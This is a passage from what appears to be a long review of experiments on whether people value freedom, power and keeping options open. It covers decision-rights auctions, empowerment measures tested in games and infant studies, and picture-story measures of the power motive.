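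Economists ask people to pay for what they want, which avoids relying on what people say about their wishes. The experiments of Bartling and colleagues left open whether principals liked deciding or disliked leaving the decision to somebody else. Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018), in *Decision Rights*, tried to separate these motives by asking whose preferences cause whose outcome:

- A person has freedom when her own preferences determine her own outcome.
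- She has power when her preferences determine another person's outcome.
- She experiences interference when another person's preferences determine her outcome.

On these definitions, picking something isn't enough for freedom. If the outcome would have been the same had she wanted something else, her preferences did not cause it. Neri and Rommeswinkel measure this influence in bits. For each combination of a preference *t* and an outcome *o*, they calculate

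log₂ [P(*o* given *t*) / P(*o*)]

and then average over all the combinations, giving the likelier ones more weight. Suppose there are two cards, A and B, and a player is equally likely to prefer either. If she picks, the probability of A is 1 when she prefers A but only 1/2 overall, so the ratio is 2 and she has one bit of freedom. If a machine picks without regard to her preference, the ratio is 1 and she has zero bits. The formulas for power and interference are the same, except that they use another person's outcomes or another person's preferences. In one version, Neri and Rommeswinkel also multiply each term by the amount of money at stake.

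They tested the three motives with 244 people at the University of Cologne, who played in pairs. One player in each pair bid between 0 and 100 points for the right to pick a card. The computer then drew a number between 1 and 100. If her bid was at least as high, she got the right and paid that many points. If her bid was lower, she paid nothing and her partner picked from a different pair of cards. Since her bid affected whether she got the right but not what she paid for it, her best strategy was to bid exactly what the right was worth to her.

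In one round, for example, the bidder's better card paid her 75 points and her worse card paid 25. Before choosing, the player who picked would learn which card was better for them, but not which was better for the other player. A bidder who won the right to pick could therefore be sure of 75 points, minus whatever she paid for that right. If her partner picked, she had an even chance of 75 or 25, which averages 50. A bidder who cared only about her average earnings would bid the difference, 25. A cautious bidder would bid more to avoid the gamble, so the researchers measured each player's caution separately, using choices between sure sums and lotteries.

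After this adjustment, players still bid too much, by an average of about 20 per cent of the stake (the difference between the better and the worse card). In this example, that is about ten points.

To find out why, Neri and Rommeswinkel changed what the right gave the bidder. In some rounds, her partner received 70 points whichever card she picked, so the right gave her no power over her partner, but she did not bid significantly less. In another version of the game, a bidder who won found only one card, which paid her the higher amount. She had nothing to choose and no power over her partner, but winning stopped her partner's preferences from determining her earnings. These players overbid about as much as players who won a real choice. Neri and Rommeswinkel conclude that most people valued the right because they disliked interference.

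They also report that dislike of interference best described 56 to 77 per cent of the players whose bids they modelled. Both figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The 56 per cent comes from 84 bidders in the two-card versions. In those versions, getting the right increased freedom exactly as much as it reduced interference, so a love of freedom would describe the bidders equally well. The 77 per cent comes from only 22 bidders in the one-card version, where dislike of interference was the only one of the three motives that could operate.

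The conclusion therefore depends on comparing how much people overbid in the different versions. In the round described above, the 64 bidders who best fitted the model of interference overbid by an average of about 19 points, and this average differed by only 0.3 points between the versions with two cards and the version with one. But the standard error of that difference was 4.4 points, so the data are compatible with a taste for freedom worth as much as nine of the 19 points.

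The experiment was also rather unlikely to detect a desire for power. A bidder never learned which card her partner preferred, so she could affect her partner's earnings but could not tell whether she was helping or harming. Neri and Rommeswinkel acknowledge that someone who enjoys power might find this unsatisfying.

A dislike of interference would explain why influence is a poor substitute for autonomy. If a worker resents her boss's control over her hours, giving her six people to manage doesn't address that complaint as long as the boss still sets them.

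### When the rival is a computer

If people keep decisions for themselves because they dislike interference from others, they should mind delegating less when a computer, rather than a person, would decide. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) tested this in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, using the delegation game of Bartling and colleagues. They analysed the decisions of 274 principals in France and Japan. Depending on the version of the game, the principal could delegate to another person, to a computer program with no other person affected, or to a program that decided on behalf of a person who had no say.

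Principals valued keeping the decision even when the only alternative was a program and nobody else was affected. The value was 36.5 points in France and 40.9 in Japan. Ferreira and colleagues attribute this to self-reliance, the desire to carry out one's own decision. They then estimated how much the other motives added:

| Motive | How they measured it | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Adding a person whom the decision affects | +5.9 | −9.5 |
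| Independence from others | Replacing the program with a person who decides | −1.1 | −12.1 |

None of these four differences was significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The researchers had expected power and independence to matter and were surprised that neither did.

The findings of Ferreira and colleagues conflict with Neri and Rommeswinkel's conclusion. Neri and Rommeswinkel's bidders paid for protection from another person even when they had no choice to make, while Ferreira and colleagues' principals wanted to keep a decision even when no other person could take it from them. The timing may explain part of the conflict. The principals, who were French and Japanese, had to choose a project and an effort level as well as the terms for delegating, so giving up the right to decide meant abandoning their own plan. The bidders did not yet know which card they would want. Ferreira and colleagues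 suggest that the wish to carry out a decision already made may crowd out the wish for independence.

People may also value freedom more than the auction suggests. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to judge, as spectators, which sets of options were better for somebody else. An overwhelming majority valued freedom for its own sake. The participants were not paying for their own options, but the result still makes it hard to believe that people are indifferent to having a choice.

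If people have a general control motive, some should also consistently want control more than others. Neri and Rommeswinkel discuss an experiment by David Owens and others in which participants gave up money to bet on their own answer to a quiz question instead of a partner's. How willing they were to do this had little relation to their scores on a questionnaire about wanting control, which covered making one's own decisions, taking the lead and avoiding other people's control. Either the questionnaire is a poor measure, or wanting control in general has little to do with paying for it in a particular case.

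### Buying power over somebody else

The experiments so far suggest that few people want power over others for its own sake. In *The Allures of Power*, Gidseg (2025) found much more of this desire by removing autonomy from the decision. Two players each started with $12.30, and one of them could spend up to $2 on the power to change the other's earnings. Spending more let her change them by more. At a rate of three to one for increases, for example, spending $1 let her raise her partner's earnings by up to $3. Depending on the round, she could only raise them, only lower them, or do either. Her own earnings were certain once she had decided how much to spend, and her partner had no decisions to make.

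About three quarters of the participants bought power in more than one round. Gidseg grouped them by how they used it. The largest group, 37 per cent, both raised and lowered their partner's earnings at least once. Another 28 per cent never lowered them, and 10 per cent never raised them.

People might pay to change another person's earnings out of generosity or spite, so Gidseg added a version in which participants could change only their partner's "points", which were worth nothing. Many participants spent as much on power over points as on power over money. Participants also often bought more power than they used, for instance paying to be able to add $3 and then adding less. It made no difference whether the partner would learn who had held the power. Gidseg concludes that many people like being able to choose from a range of outcomes for somebody else.

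This is good evidence that people can want influence even when it doesn't increase their autonomy, and it counts against the view that people seek power only to be free. A related experiment by Seda Ertac and others, which Neri and Rommeswinkel describe, found that people would pay to decide for another person, though less than they would pay to decide for themselves. Both experiments would fit with people having a weak wish for influence and a stronger wish for autonomy.

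But Gidseg's participants had little to do in the game except buy power, and some may have paid a dollar to make it more interesting. Those who paid to change worthless points may also have enjoyed having an effect on something, whether or not it belonged to another person, as White's theory of effectance would suggest. Adding points that belonged to nobody would test this. If people paid just as much to change those, the apparent wish for power over others would be a more general wish to make things happen.

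Gidseg's game could also test substitution better than asking people to imagine being a boss or an employee. Experimenters could give some participants a real choice over their own earnings and others none, keeping average pay equal, and then offer to sell all of them power over a partner. If people have a single control motive, those who had the choice should buy less power than those who didn't, whereas if the drives are separate, both groups should buy the same amount. Selling an unrelated treat at the same price would show whether mood explained any difference.

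## Do people seek to keep their options open in general?

Someone who wants to pick her own card or change a partner's earnings wants control over one particular thing, whereas someone who wanted general power would want more options of every kind. The closest measure of this that researchers have tested on people is called empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 in work on artificial life, and it also appears in theories of power-seeking by AI systems, which a later section covers.

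### Counting options in bits

Empowerment is the largest mutual information that an agent can create between its actions and the states that follow them. Mutual information is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an agent in situation *s*, the formula is:

empowerment(*s*) = max over P(*a*) of Σ P(*a*) P(*s′* given *a*) log₂ [P(*s′* given *a*) / P(*s′*)]

Here *a* is an action the agent could take, and P(*a*) is how often it takes that action. P(*s′* given *a*) is the chance that the action leads to state *s′*, and P(*s′*) is the overall chance of that state across all actions. The sum runs over every pair of action and state. Neri and Rommeswinkel's measure of freedom has the same form, with preferences in place of actions.

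*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) tested people's understanding of this idea with three pretend star-making machines, each with a big, a medium and a small slot. One machine made the same star whichever slot a person used, another made a star of random size, and the third reliably made a different size of star for each slot.

If a person uses the three slots equally often, mutual information is the variety of the stars minus the variety that remains once we know which slot she used. The last row adds an imaginary faulty machine that gives the right size 80 per cent of the time and each wrong size 10 per cent.

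| Machine | Variety of stars (bits) | Variety left once the slot is known (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same star every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random star | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Each slot gives its own size | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Each slot usually gives its own size | 1.58 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

The score of 1.58 is log₂ 3, because the third machine lets her choose any of three results. The random machine produces as many sizes but scores zero, because she can't choose which one she gets. The faulty machine scores less than 1 bit, which is what a reliable machine with only two sizes would score.

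The formula takes a maximum because empowerment depends on what an agent could do, not on what it usually does. If she always used the big slot on the third machine, the stars would never vary and her choices would create no information, but she would still have 1.58 bits of empowerment.

Tarsney's simplest definition of general power leaves many pairs of situations unranked. Empowerment gives every situation a number, but only because it ignores how much the outcomes matter. A dial with 1,000 distinguishable shades of light scores about 10 bits, while a switch that decides whether a woman's daughter recovers from an illness scores 1 bit. Any mother would choose the switch, so people can't simply want as many bits as possible. At most, they might want influence over differences they already care about, and other motives would have to explain why they care.

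Researchers face the same problem when they calculate empowerment, because they have to decide which differences make two states distinct. In the star machines, a star's size counts but its exact position on the screen doesn't.

### Infants who make things move

Yiu and colleagues argue that people seek empowerment from early infancy. They cite experiments from the 1970s in which Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a mobile to an infant's foot, so that kicking made the mobile move. Infants as young as three months learned to move the mobile by kicking, and varied their kicks while watching what happened.

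In similar studies, infants turned their heads on a pressure-sensitive pillow to move a mobile or switch on a pattern of lights. They kept doing this after they had mostly stopped watching the display and only glanced at it to check that it had worked. They also smiled and cooed when their own movements caused the effect, but not when it happened regardless of what they did. Rovee-Collier concluded that control itself seemed to have become the reward.

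In a 2023 study by Aliza Sloan and others, infants whose kicks moved a mobile alternated between kicking and lying still. An infant who only wanted to see the mobile move would have little reason to lie still, because that stops it. Alternating makes sense if the infant wants influence, since being able to start and stop something gives more influence than only being able to start it. But alternating is also the best way to find out whether the kicks are causing the movement, so curiosity would explain it equally well.

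The smiles are better evidence that having an effect is pleasant in itself, and they fit Leotti and colleagues' view that the desire for control is innate. But these infants had already been fed for months when they cried, so they could have learned that having an effect is useful. The studies also show that infants like influencing what is in front of them, which may be quite different from wanting many options for later.

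### Choosing a machine for work or for play

In their own experiment, Yiu and colleagues showed the three star machines to 80 children aged five to ten and to 120 adults. Each participant watched nine stars come out of each machine. They then had to make things the machines had not yet made, such as an extra small star, using a new, smaller slot on each machine. The correct choice was the new slot on the third machine, which 81 per cent of adults and 46 per cent of children picked. Guessing among the three new slots would be correct 33 per cent of the time.

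The researchers then asked which machine participants would keep if they had to "work to make new things". For this purpose, 75 per cent of adults and 48.75 per cent of children chose the third machine. When the purpose was to have more things to play with, 59 per cent of adults and 31 per cent of children chose it, and the children's choices were spread almost evenly over the three machines. Both age groups chose the random machine more often for play than for work.

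If people wanted options in general, their preference should depend less on whether the machine was for work or play. Someone who has to make new things on request has an obvious use for a machine that reliably controls size, so the answers about work show that people recognise useful control. The answers about play are more relevant to a separate motive, but they suggest one only in adults, and the adults gave up nothing to get the machine they preferred. The children's answers are hard to interpret because more than half of the children failed to make the extra small star, and some may not have understood what the third machine could do.

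A second experiment, with 66 children and 60 adults, used two machines. On the first, the slot determined the star's size, and its brightness varied at random. On the second, the slot determined the star's brightness, and its size varied at random. When asked which machine they would keep to make bigger things, 73 per cent of children and 80 per cent of adults chose the first. For making brighter things, 71 per cent of children and 88 per cent of adults chose the second.

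Yiu and colleagues treat this as more evidence that people seek empowerment. But the two machines have the same empowerment, log₂ 3 bits each, because the random feature adds none, so empowerment alone can't explain why people preferred one to the other. People wanted control over the feature they had been asked to change, as we would expect if they saw control as a means to an end.

### Gambling rooms with more control

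A better test would offer people more control without more reward. Mistry and Liljeholm tried this with 24 students in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control* (2016), using an earlier version of the gambling rooms in Giovanni and Liljeholm's study. In a matched room, both slot machines gave the same mix of coloured tokens. In a mixed room, one machine gave green tokens 70 per cent of the time, the other gave blue tokens 70 per cent of the time, and both gave red tokens otherwise. A mixed room therefore offered 0.7 bits of empowerment and a matched room none.

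When all the machines paid the same on average, students clearly preferred mixed rooms. A second experiment, with another 24 students, ruled out the explanation that they simply liked seeing more colours. When a computer played the mixed room by alternating between its machines, so that students would see all the colours without controlling them, the preference disappeared.

In other rounds of the first experiment, the token values made one kind of machine pay an average of $2.30 in pretend money and the other $1.60. Students strongly preferred a mixed room to a room with two of the worse machines. When the alternative was a room with two of the better machines, their choices did not differ significantly from chance. Mistry and Liljeholm valued the mixed room at $1.95, the average of its two machines, and so concluded that students were giving up money for control.

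But a student in a mixed room could play the better machine every time and average $2.30, the same as in the room with two of the better machines. Someone interested only in money would therefore be indifferent between those two rooms and would strongly prefer the mixed room to the one with two bad machines. The students' choices roughly fit this pattern.

Money could also explain the preference in rounds where all the machines paid the same, because token values could change after students had committed to a room, as in Giovanni and Liljeholm's study. Mistry and Liljeholm accept that the preference might shrink or disappear if the values never changed.

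In Giovanni and Liljeholm's 2026 study, however, the current drug and alcohol users lacked the usual preference for rooms with control, but won about as large a share of the available money in such rooms as people who had abstained for months. This is evidence that the preference is not just a by-product of being good at using control, though it could still depend on foresight when choosing a room.

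### A game about making new things

The largest study of empowerment in people, *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023), analysed 29,493 players of the computer game Little Alchemy 2, who made about 4.7 million attempts to combine elements. Players start with water, fire, earth and air. Combining two elements sometimes creates a new one, which can then be combined with others. Fire and earth make lava, for example, and a long chain leads to life and eventually to a human. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 of its 259,560 possible combinations work. On average, players made 158 attempts and found 51 elements.

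Brändle and colleagues simplified empowerment to the number of different elements that an element can produce when combined with any other. A human can produce 83 elements, including love and ninja, while an alien can produce only a UFO. This simplification is reasonable because, when each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results, so both measures rank elements in the same order.

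Players could not know in advance what would work, so the researchers estimated what a sensible player might expect. They trained neural networks on the meanings of the elements' names and on parts of the game's rules to predict whether a combination would succeed and what it would produce. If a combination had a 60 per cent chance of working, and was certain to produce a human if it worked, it would score 0.6 × 83, or about 50.

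The researchers then compared each combination players tried with a random alternative. Players favoured combinations with higher empowerment (regression coefficient 0.38). They also favoured elements they had rarely used, which suggests curiosity about what those elements might do, but this effect was smaller (0.22). Players were also more likely to keep playing after creating elements with many uses.

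Players who only wanted their next combination to work would show some of the same pattern, because a failed combination creates no options. Brändle and colleagues therefore ran an analysis in which the player's choice and the random alternative either both worked or both failed. Players still favoured elements with more uses, but the coefficient was only 0.08. This is not strictly comparable with the 0.38, because the analysis used the game's true rules instead of the networks' estimates. Even so, it suggests that much of the apparent preference for options was an attempt to find combinations that work.

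To test whether players relied on what the elements meant, the researchers built two smaller versions of the game with identical rules. In the first, 97 people played with ordinary names and pictures, and in the second, 98 people played with scrambled pictures and nonsense names such as "Vode" and "Phrime". The coefficient for empowerment was 0.30 in the first version and −0.05 in the second, while the preference for rarely used elements was about the same in both. People can apparently seek options only when they know enough to recognise them. We would expect this result whether people want options for their own sake or as a means, because they can't pursue either aim without knowing what the elements mean.

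### A good planner would do the same

The main difficulty with the Little Alchemy result is that the goal of the game is to make new elements. A human leads to 83 of them, so a player who cared only about the size of her collection, and could think two moves ahead, would also prefer humans to aliens. Choosing by empowerment is a good way to build a collection. In Brändle and colleagues' simulations, a program that chose combinations by their true empowerment collected more elements than people did.

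Brändle and colleagues call the drive for empowerment intrinsic because the online players received no reward. But a person can play a game for its own sake and still treat everything in it as a means to an end, as chess players do when they try to control the centre of the board. In the two smaller versions, players earned ten cents for every new element. Those who saw meaningful names and pictures therefore had a financial reason to seek options, and they behaved much like the unpaid players online. Evidently, the measure can't be used to distinguish a love of options from a wish for money.

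Results from language models support the same interpretation. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) tested four models from 2024 on Little Alchemy 2 and analysed their choices in a similar way. Three of the models gave almost no weight to empowerment and found between 9 and 35 elements in 500 attempts, compared with 42 for people. The fourth, OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, gave empowerment more weight than people did and found 177. This is probably because o1 was better at working out which elements would be useful. If better reasoning can raise the weight on empowerment this much, a high weight in a person is weak evidence of a special motive.

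Artificial agents with known rewards provide more direct evidence. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), a fuller version of a 2023 workshop paper, studied 26 children, 24 adults and several artificial agents in Crafter, a game like Minecraft. The human players had up to 20 minutes to gather materials, make tools, find food and fight monsters. They had no score and no instructions about what to aim for.

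People who achieved more in the game also had higher empowerment and experienced a wider variety of situations. In both people and agents, variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that seeking variety may be more useful early in exploration and seeking control more useful later.

The correlation between empowerment and achievement is weak evidence about motives, partly because of how the researchers calculated empowerment. They used only the results of actions that a player had tried, and added up the scores for all the situations she had met. A player who makes a pickaxe and uses it on stone therefore gains empowerment, whatever she wanted the pickaxe for. The researchers also trained one agent with rewards only for staying healthy and reaching specific achievements, such as making tools. It got no reward for gaining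 options or control, yet it reached higher empowerment than the children. This shows that an agent can gain a lot of empowerment by pursuing particular goals, though it isn't a fair comparison of ability because the agent had far more practice than the children.

### How to tell the two apart

To test whether people value options for their own sake or only as part of a plan, experimenters would have to offer them options that don't help them get anything else they want. Little Alchemy could be used for this with small changes. If players knew that their next combination would be their last, an element's future uses would be worthless. A player who only wanted a large collection would no longer care whether she made a human or an alien, while one who valued options for their own sake would still prefer the human, the more versatile element. Habit might produce the same preference at first,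 so players would need to face many such last moves, with a small charge for choosing the more versatile element. If they kept paying after seeing that it brought them nothing, habit and planning would both be poor explanations.

Experimenters could also give players a single target. Someone paid only for making a UFO needs an alien but not a human. If she still took extra steps to make humans, she would be giving up time or money for options she didn't need. In the gambling rooms, experimenters would only need to fix the value of every colour in advance and pay real money.

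None of the studies described here included such a test. Munuera and colleagues came closest, finding that participants preferred to choose even when they had learned that choosing would not increase their reward. But that experiment compared having a choice with having none. People who like to pick for themselves might be as happy with two images as with twenty, whereas people who want options in general should prefer twenty.

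### Why a wish for options would not be enough

Even if people want options for their own sake, this could not be their only motive for exploring. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) simulated agents in a small grid world with walls, deadly lava and slippery ice. One agent, rewarded only for being in places with high empowerment, stayed where it started for all 10,000 steps. It had no experience of the other squares and could not predict what its actions would do there, so those squares seemed to offer no control.

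Another agent received a reward for gaining information. It explored more thoroughly than any other, but often died because it kept returning to the ice to try to learn its random movements, and slid into the lava. An agent with both rewards explored most of the grid and learned to avoid the ice. These agents measured their control only one step ahead, so an agent that understood how distant places might increase its options could behave differently. But it would first need some knowledge of those places, and wanting options gives it little reason to seek that knowledge when it can't yet tell that there are any options to gain.

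Unlike the agent that stayed in its corner, people explore. Infants try out new movements, players of Little Alchemy return to elements they have neglected, and some children in Yiu and colleagues' experiment wanted to keep the random star machine to play with, although it gave them no control.

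## Is the desire for power one trait, separate from other motives?

Most of the experiments described so far put everyone in the same situation to see what people in general want. Personality psychologists study how people differ, and many of them treat the desire for power as a lasting trait. If it is a single trait, different ways of measuring it should identify the same people. If it comes from a general control motive, people with a strong desire for power should also want choice, money and success more than others do.

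### Finding power in invented stories

In the Picture Story Exercise, the best-known measure of the power motive, people write stories about pictures instead of reporting whether they want power. They look at each picture, such as one of a ship's captain talking to a passenger, for about ten seconds and then write for about five minutes. The exercise usually includes four to eight pictures, and trained coders count the images of power in the stories. David McClelland and John Atkinson developed the method because they thought people had little insight into their own motives. Psychologists call motives inferred from such stories "implicit" and self-reported motives "explicit."

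Researchers decided what counts as an image of power by comparing stories by people whose desire for power had probably just been aroused with stories by people in a neutral state. In the 1950s, Joseph Veroff collected stories from student candidates who were waiting for election results. David Winter later showed some students a film of President Kennedy's inauguration and others a film about science equipment. Themes more common in the aroused group's stories became scoring categories.

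The method depends on knowing what the situation aroused. Waiting for election results also makes people anxious, and an inauguration may inspire patriotism. *Measuring implicit motives* (Schultheiss and Pang, 2007), a guide to the method, reports that researchers came to think Veroff's categories measured fear of weakness more than a positive wish for power. Winter then broadened the definition of the power motive to a concern with having an impact on others.

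Winter's 1994 manual recognises six kinds of power image: forceful action, control, persuasion, help that nobody asked for, impressing people and arousing strong emotions in them. It also covers achievement and affiliation, the wish for friendly relationships. Here is how a coder might score a short invented story about the captain and the passenger:

| Sentence | Image |
|---|---|
| A merchant wants the ship to sail before the storm. | None |
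| He argues with the captain until the captain gives in. | Power (persuasion) |
| At dinner he boasts about his travels so that the other passengers will admire him. | Power (impressing people) |
| A sailor notices how pale he looks and offers him advice about seasickness. | Power (help nobody asked for) |
| That night the merchant lies awake, missing his wife. | Affiliation |

The writer gets three points for power and one for affiliation. Three is a lot for one story, since students in one study averaged about five power images over eight stories. Longer stories contain more images, so researchers adjust the scores for length. The sailor's advice counts as much as the merchant's boasting, so a writer whose characters always help people can score as high as one whose characters always bully them.

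### Can such a test be reliable?

Coders generally agree about what the stories contain. In *The reliability of a Picture Story Exercise measure of implicit motives*, Schultheiss, Liening and Schad (2008) had 90 students write about the same eight pictures twice, two weeks apart. Two coders' power scores correlated at 0.86 for the first session and 0.78 for the second.

The students were less consistent than the coders. Their power scores in the two sessions correlated at only 0.39. Schultheiss and Pang had combined earlier studies of several motives and found that the expected correlation falls with time:

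expected correlation = 0.71 − 0.13 × log₁₀(days between tests)

This gives 0.56 after two weeks and about 0.37 after a year.

Scores also varied widely from one picture to the next. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the parts of a test agree, was 0.38 in the first session and 0.43 in the second. For questionnaires on motives, it usually exceeds 0.75. In 1972 the sociologist Doris Entwisle argued that a test with so little internal agreement was unlikely to predict anything.

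Atkinson replied that motives rise and fall. He argued that writing about power satisfies the desire for a while, so the person's next story contains less about power. That would make the desire for power a drive in the full sense, with its own point of satisfaction. But when Francis Tuerlinckx and others tested this idea on a very large set of stories, they found no sign that expressing a motive in one story made it less likely to appear in the next.

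Schultheiss, Liening and Schad suggest instead that each person responds to particular situations. One student wrote a lot about power in his stories about the captain, some trapeze artists and two women in a café, but little in those about a laboratory and a boxer, and his pattern was similar two weeks later. Most students were less consistent. On average, a student's pattern across the eight pictures in one session correlated at only 0.21 with their pattern in the other. If this explanation is right, the total score may combine several narrower wishes, such as wanting to influence strangers but not colleagues.

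Gruber and Kreuzpointner (2013), in *Measuring the Reliability of Picture Story Exercises like the TAT*, attribute the low agreement within these tests to how researchers calculate it. They argue that researchers should treat the scoring categories, not the pictures, as the parts of the test, and they found generally higher agreement when they did. High agreement among the power categories would be a good sign that power is one trait, because it would mean that people who write about persuasion also write about impressing and helping. However, one of the study's data sets came from Heinz Heckhausen's work on achievement, so the result may not apply to power.

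### What high scorers do

Despite these problems, power scores predict some behaviour. *Implicit motives*, a review by Schultheiss (2008), describes an experiment in which participants argued for their views on animal testing. Judges who watched the videos found high scorers more persuasive and competent, but no more assertive and no less friendly. High scorers also gestured more and spoke more fluently. Other studies found that they were more likely to reach senior management, make risky bets to get attention, buy extravagant cars and prefer jobs that involve teaching.

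Winter also scored the inaugural speeches of American presidents for power motivation. Presidents with high scores were more likely to enter wars and to be assassinated, and historians rate them more highly. This is weak evidence about individual motives, since there have been few presidents and many had speechwriters.

A single wish to have an impact could explain why the same people enjoy teaching and buy flashy cars. But the scoring system counts helping, persuading and showing off toward the same score, so people with high scores may want quite different things.

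Experiments on reward and punishment give better evidence of a single motive. In several, participants learned sequences of movements during a contest without realising it. People with high power scores were better at sequences that had come before a win and worse at those that had come before a defeat. In another experiment, high scorers frowned more than others at a person who acted dominantly. Schultheiss concludes that such people enjoy having an impact on others and dislike others having an impact on them. This would connect the desire for influence with the dislike of interference that Neri and Rommeswinkel found in their auctions. But someone who mainly wants to win would show the same pattern of learning.

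### Does power have its own hormones?

Early hormone studies suggested that the body might regulate the desire for power separately, as it does thirst. Schultheiss reports that in men with high power scores, testosterone rose after they won a contest and fell after they lost one.

Oxford, Tiedtke and colleagues (2017), in *Endocrine and aggressive responses to competition are moderated by contest outcome*, tested this with 326 people. Participants competed alone or in pairs in a ten-round reaction game against prerecorded video opponents. The computer fixed the results in advance so that winners won eight rounds and losers lost eight. Before each round, players set the volume of a noise their opponent would hear after losing, and the researchers used the chosen volume to measure aggression.

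Women who were not taking hormonal contraceptives showed roughly the expected pattern. Among those with high power scores, testosterone rose after winning and fell after losing. In men with high power scores, it rose after losing and fell after winning, the reverse of the earlier findings. Power scores were not directly linked to aggression in either sex.

Results for the stress hormone cortisol are also mixed. In an experiment by Michelle Wirth and others, described in *Winning Isn't Everything*, cortisol fell after a win and rose after a defeat in people with high power scores, and did the opposite in people with low scores. In the study by Oxford and colleagues, high scores predicted a rise in cortisol after losing, but only among men who competed in pairs. *The Relationship Between Multidimensional Motivation and Endocrine-Related Responses*, a 2021 review, describes one experiment in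 which people with higher power motivation had a larger cortisol response to social stress and another in which they had a smaller one.

Even consistent hormone results would not show that the desire for power is regulated separately from other motives. Testosterone and cortisol have many other functions, and a hormone change after a contest may be a response to the result rather than a cause of the wish to win. These studies also don't identify any bodily signals that start and stop the desire for power, like those that start and stop thirst.

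### Two desires for power?

People who write about power in their stories are not usually those who say they want it. This could be because the two kinds of measure differ so much. A questionnaire might ask whether someone would like to be a judge, while a story might be about a couple by a river. Schultheiss, Yankova and colleagues (2009), in *Are Implicit and Explicit Motive Measures Statistically Independent?*, removed most of these differences. They had 190 students write stories about eight pictures and later answer a questionnaire about the same pictures. For each picture, students imagined being one of the people in it and said whether they would, for example, try to persuade, impress or control the others. The questionnaire's statements closely followed the categories that coders used for the stories.

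Power scores from the stories and the questionnaire correlated at only 0.18, which means they shared about 3 per cent of their variation. The researchers suspect that even this small correlation was due to chance, because a joint test of all nine correlations between the two measures was not significant. But that test also covered achievement and affiliation, and weak correlations for those motives could hide a real one for power.

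Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, combined studies published up to 2009. Across 20 samples with 2,282 people, the correlation between the two kinds of measure was 0.04 for power, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.13. It was 0.14 for achievement and 0.12 for affiliation. They had expected the lowest figure for power, because people may be reluctant to admit that they want it. But the confidence intervals for the three motives overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

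Could unreliable measurement explain such low figures? Random error makes any correlation look smaller than it is. Two measures of exactly the same trait should correlate at about the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the reliability of the stories is 0.39, their stability over two weeks, and that of the matched questionnaire is 0.64, its alpha, this gives:

√(0.39 × 0.64) = 0.50

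The correlation of 0.18 in the matched test could therefore reflect a true correlation of about 0.36 (0.18 / 0.50), which is no longer negligible. But the combined studies found a correlation of only 0.03, and the same correction for unreliable measurement raises it to just 0.05. Unreliable measurement explains some of why the matched test fell short of a perfect correlation, but not why most studies find almost no link.

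The two kinds of score also predict different things. In a 1999 experiment that Schultheiss describes, people played a computer game in which a high score would knock earlier players off a ranking list. Power scores from stories predicted how well people played but not how committed they said they were to reaching the top. Scores on a dominance questionnaire predicted stated commitment (a correlation of 0.30) but not performance. *Relationships between implicit motives, self-attributed motives, and personal goal commitments*, an analysis of 309 people in the United States and Germany, found that people's personal goals matched the motives they reported but not those in their stories.

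McClelland concluded that people have two motivational systems. Implicit motives come from early emotional learning, and explicit motives come from a person's values and self-image. If he was right, "the desire for power" can refer to either an implicit or an explicit motive. A woman may greatly enjoy influencing people without thinking of herself as ambitious. A man may try to become a manager because he believes that successful men should, then find that he doesn't enjoy giving orders.

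The distinction also limits what the substitution experiments can show. When people deprived of choice say how much they want a position of power, they probably report an explicit motive. Having either choice or power might reduce people's stated wish for the other without changing how much pleasure the other would bring them. Just adding pictures to a questionnaire can't settle this. Schultheiss (2021), in *Discrepancies Between Explicit Feelings of Power and Implicit Power Motives*, argues that tests in which people judge ready-made statements about pictures measure something close to explicit motives.

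### Wanting control, dominance, prestige or leadership

Even explicit measures differ in what they include in the desire for power. In 1979 Jerry Burger and Harris Cooper published a 20-item questionnaire on the desire for control. Its items cover whether people like to make their own decisions, would rather lead than follow, and check everything on a car before a long trip. Total scores are fairly reliable, correlating at about 0.75 between tests six weeks apart. They correlate only weakly, at −0.19, with scores on a scale measuring the belief that outside forces decide what happens, so wanting control is mostly distinct from thinking one has it.

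A single score for wanting control may combine several motives. Burger and Cooper found that the items formed several groups, including leadership, preparing for trouble and avoiding dependence on others. Someone who prepares carefully but hates managing people could get the same total as someone who likes to lead but takes few precautions.

In 2019, Felix Suessenbach and others divided the power motive differently, into dominance, prestige and leadership, which are roughly the wishes to get one's way by force, to be admired and to take charge of a group. They treat the three as related but separate. Under Winter's system for scoring stories, forceful action, impressing people and persuading them all count as signs of one motive. Researchers can therefore list similar behaviours but disagree about how many motives produce them.

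In *An IRT Analysis of Motive Questionnaires*, Schönbrodt and Gerstenberg (2012) compared existing power questionnaires. The table lists some of their correlations alongside those from Schultheiss and colleagues' matched test.

| Measures compared | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Power in stories and a dominance questionnaire | 0.02 | Schultheiss and colleagues |
| Power in stories and the matched questionnaire | 0.18 | Schultheiss and colleagues |
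| Matched power questionnaire and a dominance questionnaire | 0.20 | Schultheiss and colleagues |
| Dominance and aggression questionnaires | 0.29 | Schultheiss and colleagues |
| New power and achievement scales | 0.47 | Schönbrodt and Gerstenberg |
| Existing power questionnaires with each other (median) | 0.61 | Schönbrodt and Gerstenberg |

The power questionnaires correlated with each other only somewhat more strongly than the new power scale did with the achievement scale. Wanting power and wanting success are therefore not very distinct, at least in what people say about themselves.

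### What appears when researchers measure many motives

Factor analysis is the usual way to decide how many traits a set of answers reflects. A factor is a variable that summarises answers which rise and fall together across people. If people who want to give orders also tend to want fame, one factor can represent both wishes.

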